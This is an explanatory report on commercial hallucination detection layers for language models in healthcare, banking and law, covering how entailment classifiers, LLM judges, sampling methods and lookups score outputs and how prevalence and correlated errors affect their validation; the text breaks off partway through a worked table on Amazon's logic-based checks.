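# Hallucination detection products in regulated industries and how they are validated

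## What a hallucination detection layer is and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. A hallucination is a statement in that text that is false or that has no support in the documents the model was supposed to work from. A hallucination detection layer is a second system that scores each output for hallucinations before it reaches the user. Depending on the score, the layer blocks the output, rewrites it, passes it to a person, or lets it through. Hospitals, banks, insurers and law firms increasingly use these layers because a wrong dose, fee or precedent can hurt somebody and bring the firm before a regulator or a court. Validating a layer means measuring how often it misses hallucinations and how often it flags outputs that contain none.

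A typical hallucination is small. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study that used simulated primary care records, describes an AI summary that gave "worsening control" as the reason for a higher dose of a diabetes drug. The reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show how well the diabetes was controlled. The AI's explanation reads well, and a busy doctor could easily believe it.

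### Supported is not the same as true

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a research survey, divides hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what we know about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the material the model received. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping schemes in use, which it takes as a sign that the field is still working out its terms. The plainest terms are *groundedness*, which is whether the supplied source text supports a statement, and *factual accuracy*, which is whether the statement is true, whatever the source says.

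A summary can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong, and medical records are often wrong. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, sampled 300 admissions from a public database of hospital records. They had one language model add to a patient's notes a possible diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, then had other models summarise the record. The main summarising model repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. It nearly always kept the hedge ("possible"), and the usual quality scores did not reflect the change. A detector that compares such a summary with the record would find the diagnosis there and approve it. Because the diagnoses were planted, these rates measure how often a bad entry is repeated once it is in the record,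 not how often AI tools create one. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries thought only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unwarranted. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in care.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. In response to one test question, LexisNexis's tool stated the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. *Reynolds* describes that standard, but the standard comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, so the answer misstated current law. A computer scientist would call the answer grounded because the supplied text supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* classifies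 it as a hallucination because the paper counts an answer as grounded only if it rests on current law.

A statement can also be true without being grounded. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, describes a doctor and patient who discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The draft note mentions diabetes, which neither of them named but most clinicians would infer. Abridge therefore sorts claims into five grades of support ("directly supported", reasonable inference, questionable inference, "unmentioned" and "contradiction") and separately rates how much harm an unsupported claim could do. Other products make strictness a setting. According to AWS's guide *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the Classic tier of Amazon's cloud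 service marks a response down even for reasonable inferences, while the Standard tier allows for reasoning, so the same note could fail the first and pass the second.

Sellers blur the distinction. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* says a score for agreement with supplied texts indicates the "overall accuracy of the response", but it cannot do so if those texts are wrong. Magesh and colleagues found that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response. The definition also affected results in *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which compared tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. Which tool performed best depended on whether a real paper cited inaccurately counted as a hallucination.

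### One output on its way through a layer

NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* gives an example with actual scores. It is set in an online shop, but a bank's detection layer has the same parts.

A customer asks a shop whether she can return a pair of nose rings. The *source* is the shop's returns policy, which excludes undergarments, swimwear and earrings from free returns. Detection layers usually get their source through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and the model answers from them. The model writes a *draft* saying that jewellery, including nose rings, is not eligible. A detector made by the company Cleanlab gives the draft a *score* of 0.58, since the policy mentions earrings but not nose rings. This is below the *threshold* of 0.7 that the shop has set, so the layer withholds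 the draft, and the customer gets an apology and is transferred to a human agent. Another draft, about refunds, scores 0.92, and the layer sends it unchanged.

In a third draft, the model told a customer who had asked for a phone number that it could not provide one. This was apparently true, because the policy contained no contact details. The detector scored the reply 0.45, and the layer blocked it. NVIDIA presents this as the guardrail working properly, but a firm that had to pay the human agents might well log it as a false alarm.

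How a product computes its score affects which errors it misses. The methods range from small trained classifiers to an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to decide whether the source supports the output. Google's support score runs from 0 to 1 and roughly approximates the fraction of claims that the source supports. In Google's example, a two-sentence answer with the right director of *Titanic* and the wrong leading actor scores 0.54. By the same measure, a ten-sentence answer with one invented sentence would score around 0.9 and pass most thresholds. Google also offers separate scores for each claim, which would expose the invented sentence, but the customer has to turn them on.

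In a banking example from AWS, the source gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late, but the draft calls it the card's "transaction charge". AWS classes the draft as ungrounded because the figure belongs to a different fee. The customer can set the threshold score anywhere from 0 to 0.99. If a draft scores below the threshold, the layer either replaces it with a stock message or records the detection and lets the draft through, depending on the customer's settings. AWS also warns that its two tiers can score the same response differently, so a bank that changes tier needs to test its thresholds again on its own data.

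Some layers correct the draft instead. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* gives the example of a medical summary that has the patient's name as Kevin when the source has Jane, and the feature changes the name to Jane. The correction feature, still in preview, revises the text to align with the source, so if the source has the wrong name, the layer will introduce that error into a correct summary. Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and current. When the feature came out, The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported that Microsoft was offering better alignment with documents but did not guarantee perfection.

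When Abridge's detector flags a claim, a second automated system reviews the detector's reasoning and either corrects the claim, deletes it, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In Abridge's example, a patient says he takes Prozac, then corrects himself to Lexapro. The first draft of the note lists Prozac, and the system changes it to Lexapro. The clinician who held the consultation then reviews the note before it enters the record. A hallucination can get past the automated checks if the detector misses it or if the second system wrongly dismisses the flag. Testing the detector alone measures only the first kind of error.

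### Who supplies the layers and who buys them

The large cloud providers sell hallucination detection alongside AI models. Amazon includes it in Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft in Azure AI Content Safety, and Google in Agent Search. Google advertises a check that takes less than half a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot to run on every reply.

Specialist vendors sell detectors that customers can attach to models from other companies, and two of these vendors found buyers in 2026. In January the recruitment network Handshake bought Cleanlab, the maker of the detector in NVIDIA's example. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, told customers that the team's "singular focus" would now be data for training frontier models. In April Cisco announced that it would buy Galileo for an undisclosed price (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cisco has since completed the purchase, and Splunk, its monitoring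 business, now sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability. Lin, in the Splunk announcement *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, promises that it will stop harmful outputs in under 200 milliseconds, using small models in place of expensive LLM judges. These deals matter to a hospital or bank that has tested a particular detector and filed the results, because a new owner may change or retire that detector.

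Other companies make software for one profession and build the detection layer in, so the customer buys a clinical note or a legal answer and gets the detector as part of the product. Abridge is the clearest example, and HLTH's *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (2025) reports that its platform is used in more than 150 health systems. LexisNexis has said that every prompt to its legal tool goes through at least five "checkpoints", though Magesh and colleagues found few public technical details.

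Firms buy detection products because otherwise people would have to read everything. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that checks clinical text against the patient's record, argues that clinicians cannot catch subtle errors in long notes by vigilance alone. In law, a proper check means opening every cited source, reading it, and judging whether it still has authority, which takes up much of the time the AI tool was supposed to save. Lin, a seller, says companies want AI agents but lack the confidence and the controls to deploy them. Buyers have some reason to ask for numbers. Damien Charlotin has tracked how legal technology vendors describe hallucinations in their marketing, and according to the summary in beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), most of the main ones overclaimed and eventually backtracked,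 at least implicitly.

### Four outcomes and the figures they produce

Once the threshold is set, a detector's verdict is a yes or a no, and each output ends in one of four ways:

- The output contains a hallucination and the detector flags it: a catch, or true positive.
- The output contains a hallucination and the detector passes it: a missed error, or false negative.
- The output is sound and the detector flags it: a false alarm, or false positive.
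- The output is sound and the detector passes it: a true negative.

*Recall* is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of outputs without hallucinations that the detector flags. *Prevalence* is the share of outputs that contain a hallucination before any check, and it depends on the model and the task.

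Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a bank raises the minimum score from 0.7 to 0.9, the layer will block more hallucinations but also more sound answers. A layer that blocked every answer would have perfect recall but be useless, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

This example uses a detector with 82% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Abridge reports that recall for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model, on one of its internal tests. Abridge gives no false-alarm rate with it, so the 10% is an assumption. The detector checks two sets of 10,000 outputs, one in which 2% contain a hallucination and one in which 20% do, and blocks every output it flags.

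| | 2% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a hallucination | 200 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 164 | 1,640 |
| Missed | 36 | 360 |
| False alarms | 980 | 800 |
| Sound outputs released | 8,820 | 7,200 |
| Released outputs that are wrong | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Precision | 14% | 67% |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy (all correct verdicts) | 89.8% | 88.4% |

The detector is the same in both columns. At 2% prevalence, about one released output in 250 contains an error, but six out of seven flags are false alarms. At 20%, the flags are mostly right, and about one released output in 21 is wrong. A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a detector, because accuracy barely changes between the two columns while the error rate that users meet rises about twelvefold. A system that passed every output would score 98% accuracy in the first column, well above the real detector, and catch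 no errors.

An F1 score depends on which class is treated as "positive". Kim and colleagues count a hallucination as the positive, so their false positive is a genuine reference that the checker wrongly flags. Chung and colleagues report sensitivity (recall) and precision for each verdict, including "Supported". When "Supported" is the positive class, a false positive is a hallucination that the detector has approved, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. In the 2% column, the same verdicts give an F1 of 0.24 if hallucinations are the positive class and 0.95 if sound outputs are. For another of its checks, Amazon uses a measure called soundness, which counts only wrong approvals and divides them by all decisions.

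### Why precision does not travel

The effect of prevalence follows from a short formula. With prevalence p, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The share of released outputs that are wrong comes from the same ingredients:

p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real data from another field. They used one detector to identify economic announcements from sudden moves in stock-index futures prices, and checked the results against official calendars. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, where every candidate was a real announcement, the detector made no false detections. On mid-month business days, where about one candidate in ten was real, 81.7% of its detections were false. Its average precision on the study's two easier sets of dates would have predicted 95.5%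 precision on those business days, but the actual figure was 18.3%.

Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from one setting to another a little less reliably than Huang and colleagues suggest. Their own counts imply recall of 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and about 66% on the business days. A hallucination detector could shift in the same way, since a wrong dose and an overruled precedent are not equally easy to spot, so the fixed 82% in the worked example is a simplification.

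HALLMARK shows how much a test set with many bad references can inflate a detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7% of the bad references and 41.1% of the good ones. Bad references made up 54% of the test set, so precision was about 71%. If one reference in fifty were bad and the flag rates stayed the same, precision would be 4%, and 24 of every 25 flags would be false.

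Both columns of the table have real-world examples. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found them in 3.4% of 1,469 responses. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools in 2024 and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though those products have changed since.

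However, these rates are not all in the same unit. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, but a clinician signs a whole note. If errors fell independently at 1.47% per sentence, about 26% of twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one. A hospital that put the sentence rate into the formula to predict how many of its notes were wrong would use the left-hand column of the table, even though its note-level rate would be higher than the one in the right-hand column.

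## How the detectors reach a verdict and what each kind cannot see

Detectors differ mainly in what they compare the draft with. Trained classifiers and LLM judges compare it with the source text, sampling methods with other answers from the same model, and lookup tools with an outside database. Each kind misses errors that also appear in the material it uses for comparison.

In this invented example, a patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. A January letter in her record gives the usual dose of 5 mg twice daily. In March her doctor halved it because of her age and low weight, and the March letter gives 2.5 mg twice daily. An AI tool summarises the record and writes, "She takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily." If a nurse acts on that sentence, the patient gets double her dose and could bleed.

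### Classifiers trained to test entailment

A text *entails* a sentence if a reader who accepts the text would have to accept the sentence. An entailment classifier is a fairly small model that takes a source and a sentence and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a typical one, with 770 million parameters, which is tiny beside a commercial chatbot. It pairs each sentence of the output with each source document and scores the pair. A score above 0.5 counts as support, and the sentence passes if at least one document supports it. If M(D, c) is 1 when document D supports sentence c and 0 when it does not, the rule is:

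verdict on c = the largest M(D, c) over all the documents

Real errors are expensive to label, so MiniCheck used GPT-4 to write most of its new training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, then a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving one sentence out produced a second document that falls just short of supporting the claim. Thousands of these examples train the classifier to respond to a single missing piece of evidence.

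A good classifier given only the March letter should score the apixaban sentence low, but it might not, because only one number in the sentence disagrees with the letter. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that checks on whole sentences miss errors of this kind, and propose extracting each name and number and matching it to the evidence. One of their measures divides the number of figures the two passages share by the number of different figures in both combined. The draft's 5 against the letter's 2.5 scores 0 out of 2, a clear mismatch. But doctors often record the change itself, as in "reduced from 5 mg to 2.5 mg", and against that line the wrong dose and the right one both score 1 out of 2. The other measures that Jia and colleagues combine with this one, including a search for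 explicit contradictions, would then have to distinguish the two doses.

The January letter causes more trouble because it fully supports the 5 mg sentence, and MiniCheck's rule requires only one supporting document. The March letter contradicts the sentence but cannot change the verdict, because the classifier has only two labels and gives a contradicting document the same 0 as an unrelated one. *MiniCheck* dropped the separate label for contradictions because they were rare in its test data, but they are not rare in a medical record that covers several years of changing prescriptions.

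Vectara sells a well-known commercial classifier, HHEM, which scores a whole response against the retrieved text. Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation* describes the score as calibrated, so that 0.95 suggests a 95% likelihood that a summary contains no hallucination. Google's support score approximates the share of claims that have support, so a score of 0.9 means different things in the two products. Vectara suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold. By Vectara's definition, a summary scoring just above that has almost an even chance of containing an error, which is too high for a list of medicines. Like precision, the calibration also depends on prevalence, so a hospital whose AI tool makes fewer or more errors than Vectara's test data cannot assume that the percentages apply to its own summaries.

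Microsoft asks the customer to specify whether the text is medical or generic, and whether it is a summary or an answer to a question. A fast mode returns only a verdict, while a slower one explains which passages lack support. Microsoft optimises the feature for English but does not reject other languages, so a bank could run it on Spanish conversations and get verdicts of unknown quality.

The length of the source also affects what a detector catches. *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes a classifier that its developers limited to 4,096 tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process. The source, question and answer must together fit in perhaps 3,000 English words. A long medical record won't fit, so other software has to pick out the relevant passages. If it picks a January letter and leaves out a March letter that changed the dose, even a perfect classifier will approve an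 answer that gives the old dose. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports that HHEM's free version often caught fewer hallucinations when the source was longer, though on one set of meeting transcripts it caught more.

LettuceDetect labels individual tokens instead of whole sentences, which lets a layer point to the exact words at fault. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, built a pipeline called HaluGate on this design. A small model first classifies the user's request by whether the answer needs checking. A request for a poem, for example, does not. A second model then takes the source, the question and the answer together and marks each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated. Finally, an entailment model compares each marked phrase with the source and labels it contradicted or unsupported, or removes the mark if the source supports it. Given the March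 letter, HaluGate should mark "5 mg" in the apixaban sentence and label it a contradiction. The layer can then block the answer, add a warning, or only log the error.

According to vLLM, the token model alone misses nearly half of all hallucinations, and about a third of its marks are wrong. The entailment step can remove wrong marks but cannot find anything the token model missed, so the complete pipeline misses at least as many hallucinations. The opening step can also cause misses, because its training examples of requests that need no checking include creative writing, and it could misclassify "write a discharge letter for this patient" as one of these. A factual question without a source gets a warning label but no check.

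These checks are fast. HaluGate adds 76 milliseconds to a typical request and 162 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, although its token step alone takes about 365 milliseconds for a 16,000-token source. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that checking a response against a 4,096-token source takes 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

A classifier of this design cannot detect omissions because it only checks whether the source supports each sentence in the draft. If the summary left out apixaban altogether, there would be no sentence about it to score, and even a blank summary would pass. To catch omissions, a detector would have to check whether each fact in the record appears in the summary. It would also need a way to determine which facts matter, because a summary is supposed to leave most of them out.

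### Language models as judges

An LLM judge gets the source and the answer in a prompt and replies in words. The judge in Databricks' *Groundedness judge & scorer* takes the user's request, the answer and the source, and returns "yes" or "no" with a written reason. More elaborate judges split the answer into claims, check each against the source, and fail the answer if any claim lacks support.

*MiniCheck* gives an example of why splitting a sentence into claims might help. In a broadcast discussion of flight delays, one speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they cannot control. An expert replies that he accepts this for weather but not for labour. An AI summary states that airlines call factors "like weather and labor problems" uncontrollable, "but experts disagree". The sentence reads well as a whole, but one of the four claims it splits into is that experts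 disagree about the weather, which the transcript does not support.

For the apixaban sentence, the judge would check that the patient takes the drug, that the dose is 5 mg, and that she takes it twice daily. A judge has an advantage over a simple classifier because it can use the dates on the two letters to work out that the March letter replaced the January one. Whether it does so depends on its instructions. A capable judge should reject the 5 mg if it is asked for the patient's *current* dose, but it could correctly answer yes and cite the January letter if it is asked only whether the documents support the claim. A firm therefore needs to test its judge again whenever it rewords the prompt.

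Splitting can also introduce errors. If the splitting step shortens a correct statement, "she took 5 mg until March", to "she took 5 mg", the judge may raise a false alarm or approve the claim without checking the end date. In MiniCheck's tests, splitting typically produced two to four facts per sentence and raised the cost by about the same factor, but improved GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. A better reason to split is that a reviewer can see which claim failed without searching the whole note.

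Checking a text claim by claim takes many judgements. *MiniCheck* cites earlier work in which biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 facts each, so checking every fact against five documents took 130 to 205 judgements per biography. Running GPT-4 on the paper's 13,000-item test set cost $107, compared with 24 cents for the small classifier. Vectara found that RAGAS, a claim-checking tool, could take 35 seconds to reach one verdict when running on GPT-4, and vLLM puts a simple GPT-4 judge at two to five seconds. These timings come from organisations that promote faster classifiers, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer small models have made each judgement cheaper and faster, but a long note still needs many of them.

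Judges that run on another company's model can also change without notice. Vectara tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges on a public dataset, using the original prompt template, but its precision and recall figures were nearly the reverse of the original results. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in between. Vectara sells a product that competes with LLM judges, and it did not prove the cause. Even so, a bank that has validated a judge would be wise to keep the model version fixed and rerun its tests whenever that version changes.

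Like a classifier, a judge that checks the draft's claims cannot detect what the draft leaves out. Unlike a classifier, it may also be the same model that wrote the draft, or a closely related one, a weakness Vectara calls an "echo chamber". Suppose the March letter contains the shorthand "apixaban 5 → 2.5 bd", where "bd" means twice daily. If the writing model misreads the arrow, a judge with similar training may misread it the same way and approve the wrong dose.

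### Sampling and measures of uncertainty

Some detectors do not need a source. They assume that a model with no firm basis for an answer will give different answers when asked again. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had a model produce a passage and then 20 more from the same prompt. For each sentence of the original passage, a language model judged whether each of the 20 supported it. The sentence's hallucination score was the fraction of the 20 judged not to support it.

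Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely the answers disagree in meaning. Their example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes named the right variant of a protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, although the question had not changed. The method has three steps:

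1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

With P(c) as the probability that an answer falls in group c, semantic entropy is

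SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The full version estimates P(c) from the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. Many commercial models do not reveal these, so a simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

Suppose the layer asks the model ten times for the patient's apixaban dose, with the record in the prompt. The simpler version gives these results:

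| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Six say 5 mg, three say 2.5 mg, one says 10 mg | 0.90 |
| All ten say 2.5 mg (right) | 0 |
| All ten say 5 mg (wrong) | 0 |
| Ten different doses | 2.30 |

The value in the first row is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1). With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the layer would flag that answer and somebody would check the dose. It would pass the second and third rows, because the method cannot tell them apart. The third row is quite possible, since 5 mg is the usual dose of apixaban and probably appears far more often in a model's training data.

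In the first row, semantic entropy flags the answer whichever dose the draft gives, because it measures how much the sampled answers to the question differ in meaning. SelfCheckGPT scores a particular sentence by the share of sampled answers that disagree with it. Applied to the same ten answers, it gives the wrong 5 mg draft 0.4, because four answers disagree with it, and a correct 2.5 mg draft 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the layer would approve the wrong dose and block the right one.

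Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well it separates correct answers from errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that did not.

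That collapse follows almost directly from the definition, since identical answers have an entropy of zero whether or not they are right. Tan and colleagues also found that every other kind of detector they tried did worse on the repeated errors, including classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. Across families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, they found that the larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If that holds for today's much stronger models, which the study did not cover, a growing share of the remaining errors will be repeated ones, which sampling cannot find.

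The evidence for sampling also comes from a task unlike clinical summarisation. Farquhar and colleagues gave the models no reference passages for their trivia and science questions, because with passages the models made too few mistakes to study. A clinical summariser always has the record, so its errors may come less from guessing at unknown facts than from misreading the record, and the same misreading can easily recur in every sample.

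Sampling also produces false alarms when answers differ only in detail. One model, asked when a television service launched, answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step put these in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer. It could separate the doses "5 mg twice daily" and "5 mg" in the same way.

Cleanlab's trust score, the detector in the online-shop example, is the main commercial product of this type. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) describes the research behind it, a confidence score for any model that a customer can reach only through its public interface. A model can be uncertain about how to respond and still respond correctly, which helps explain why the shop's layer blocked an apparently true reply about its phone number. NVIDIA attributes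 the low score partly to the missing contact details and partly to "uncertainty in the LLM's response".

Detectors that rely on sampling must run the model several extra times for each verdict. For a ten-sentence summary, SelfCheckGPT's prompt version needs 20 more summaries and 200 yes-or-no judgements. Semantic entropy needs ten more answers per question, plus 18 entailment tests if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. SelfCheckGPT also describes a measure that needs no extra samples, based on the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. This requires access to those probabilities, and a model could easily assign a high probability to "5 mg" even if that dose is wrong.

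### Looking it up in a trusted record

A lookup checks the draft against a record that does not depend on the model or on the documents in the prompt. Legal citations suit this well because every reported case has a fixed address. A thorough check has five steps:

1. Extract the citation from the draft, along with the statement that it is supposed to support.
2. Search a case database for it. An invented case usually fails here.
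3. Compare the details. "410 U.S. 113" is the address of *Roe v. Wade*, so a tool that searches only for the address will find a real case whatever name the draft attaches to it.
4. Fetch the opinion and decide whether it supports the statement.
5. Check whether later courts have overruled the case. Lawyers use services called citators for this, such as Shepard's from LexisNexis and KeyCite from Thomson Reuters.

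Steps 2 and 3 are quick and nearly mechanical. A tool that stops there will approve a real case cited for something it never decided, such as a line from a dissent presented as the ruling. Step 4 is an entailment problem again, so the tool needs a classifier or an LLM judge, which adds cost and makes mistakes of its own. Opinions can run to dozens of pages, so the tool may also have to choose which passages to check.

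The abortion-law answer from LexisNexis's tool could pass all five steps, because they examine only *Reynolds*, the case the answer cited. To catch the error, the check would have to trace the legal rule back to *Casey*, the overruled case it came from, and look up that case too.

A lookup can miss a very recent or unpublished decision that is not in its database, so the firm has to decide whether a "not found" result should block the draft or prompt a person to look for the case. The lookup does not check sentences without a citation, and it does not detect when the draft leaves out the other side's leading case, which a judge would want to see. Amazon's logic-based checks, which test an answer against a customer's rules written in formal logic, similarly depend on the quality of those rules.

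Which record a detector checks matters as much as the record's quality. A drug reference book would list 5 mg twice daily as a normal dose of apixaban, so a detector using it would pass the sentence about the patient. Checking the sentence against the prescription now on file at her pharmacy would reveal the error.

### Why a second detector helps less than expected

Because the methods fail in different ways, it is tempting to run two and block an output if either one flags it. How much that helps depends on how often both miss the same error. If each detector misses a share m of hallucinations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

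share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that the detectors always miss the same errors.

The detector in the earlier worked example has 82% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and it checks 10,000 outputs, 2,000 of which contain a hallucination. The table adds a second detector with the same rates and assumes that the two detectors' false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

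| | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Released outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 360 | 800 | 4.8% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 65 | 1,520 | 1.0% |
| Two, correlation 0.07 | 85 | 1,470 | 1.3% |
| Two, correlation 0.42 | 189 | 1,218 | 2.7% |
| Two, correlation 0.56 | 230 | 1,117 | 3.2% |

A buyer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 65 errors to get through, but at a correlation of 0.56 the number is 230, about three and a half times as many. The second detector still catches 130 errors that the first one missed, but it adds 317 false alarms. If the layer blocked only when both detectors agreed, it would have fewer false alarms than one detector alone but would miss more hallucinations. It would miss 655 if the detectors' misses were independent and 490 at a correlation of 0.56.

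The correlations in the table come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026). They asked language models to pick the better of two responses and compared the picks with trusted labels. Three frontier judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which is close to the 7.4 or so that the formula gives for two judges with an 8% error rate. The multiple is smaller for less accurate detectors, which is why it is only about 3.5 in the table.

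Across six frontier judges, errors were about as correlated between providers (0.42) as between three Google models (0.40), so buying from different companies did not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors between models from the same developer, and also between models that were individually accurate. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open model brought the correlation down to 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' tests, but the small models were only about 66% accurate. On the main dataset, a majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

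These judges were choosing between responses, not looking for hallucinations, so the correlations are only a guide. Tan and colleagues found that when one model repeated an error in every sample, a second model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This result is less encouraging for detectors than it looks, because the study compared free-form answers, which can be wrong in many ways. A detector's verdict is a yes or a no, so two detectors that are both wrong about an output have made the same error. In that respect, the two-way choices that Hossain and colleagues studied are closer to what a detection layer does.

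Using two different types of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models, and passing work from one type to the other brought only small gains. Some firms send an output to a person when their detectors disagree, but this fails when the detectors share an error. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), an agreement check cannot find a shared error that is internally consistent, because there is no contradiction to detect.

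A firm can measure the correlation by running both detectors on the same labelled outputs and counting the hallucinations that both miss. The labelled set needs to include errors that come from the source itself, because these can produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 hallucinations repeat an outdated document, like the January letter, and neither detector can catch any of them. Even if the detectors are independent on everything else, both will miss about 214 errors, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5. Adding a third or fourth detector that uses the same documents could never bring the number below 200, but the firm could do so by removing the January letter from the source or checking doses against the pharmacy's current list.

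## Amazon's published test of its logic-based checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, markets a logic-based detector called Automated Reasoning checks to regulated firms whose answers follow from written rules, such as who qualifies for a mortgage or a refund. When the product went on general sale, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the figure to finance, healthcare and legal firms in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither announcement describes a test that produced the figure.

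*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, reports a test of the product with counts for every outcome. In its strictest setting, the product wrongly approved 10 of 558 faulty answers, but it also approved only 169 of 1,131 correct ones.

### From a policy document to a verdict

The customer uploads a policy document. A language model goes through it passage by passage and writes variables, such as the visitor's age group, and rules that connect them. The customer's staff can then test and correct the rules. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, several language models each translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then compares the premises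 and conclusion with the rules.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission policy. Entry costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits in blocks of five, at 60 cents per credit. Each credit covers $1 of the fee, up to half of it. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

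A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough. There are two ways for her to pay:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.125 cash = $32.125 |
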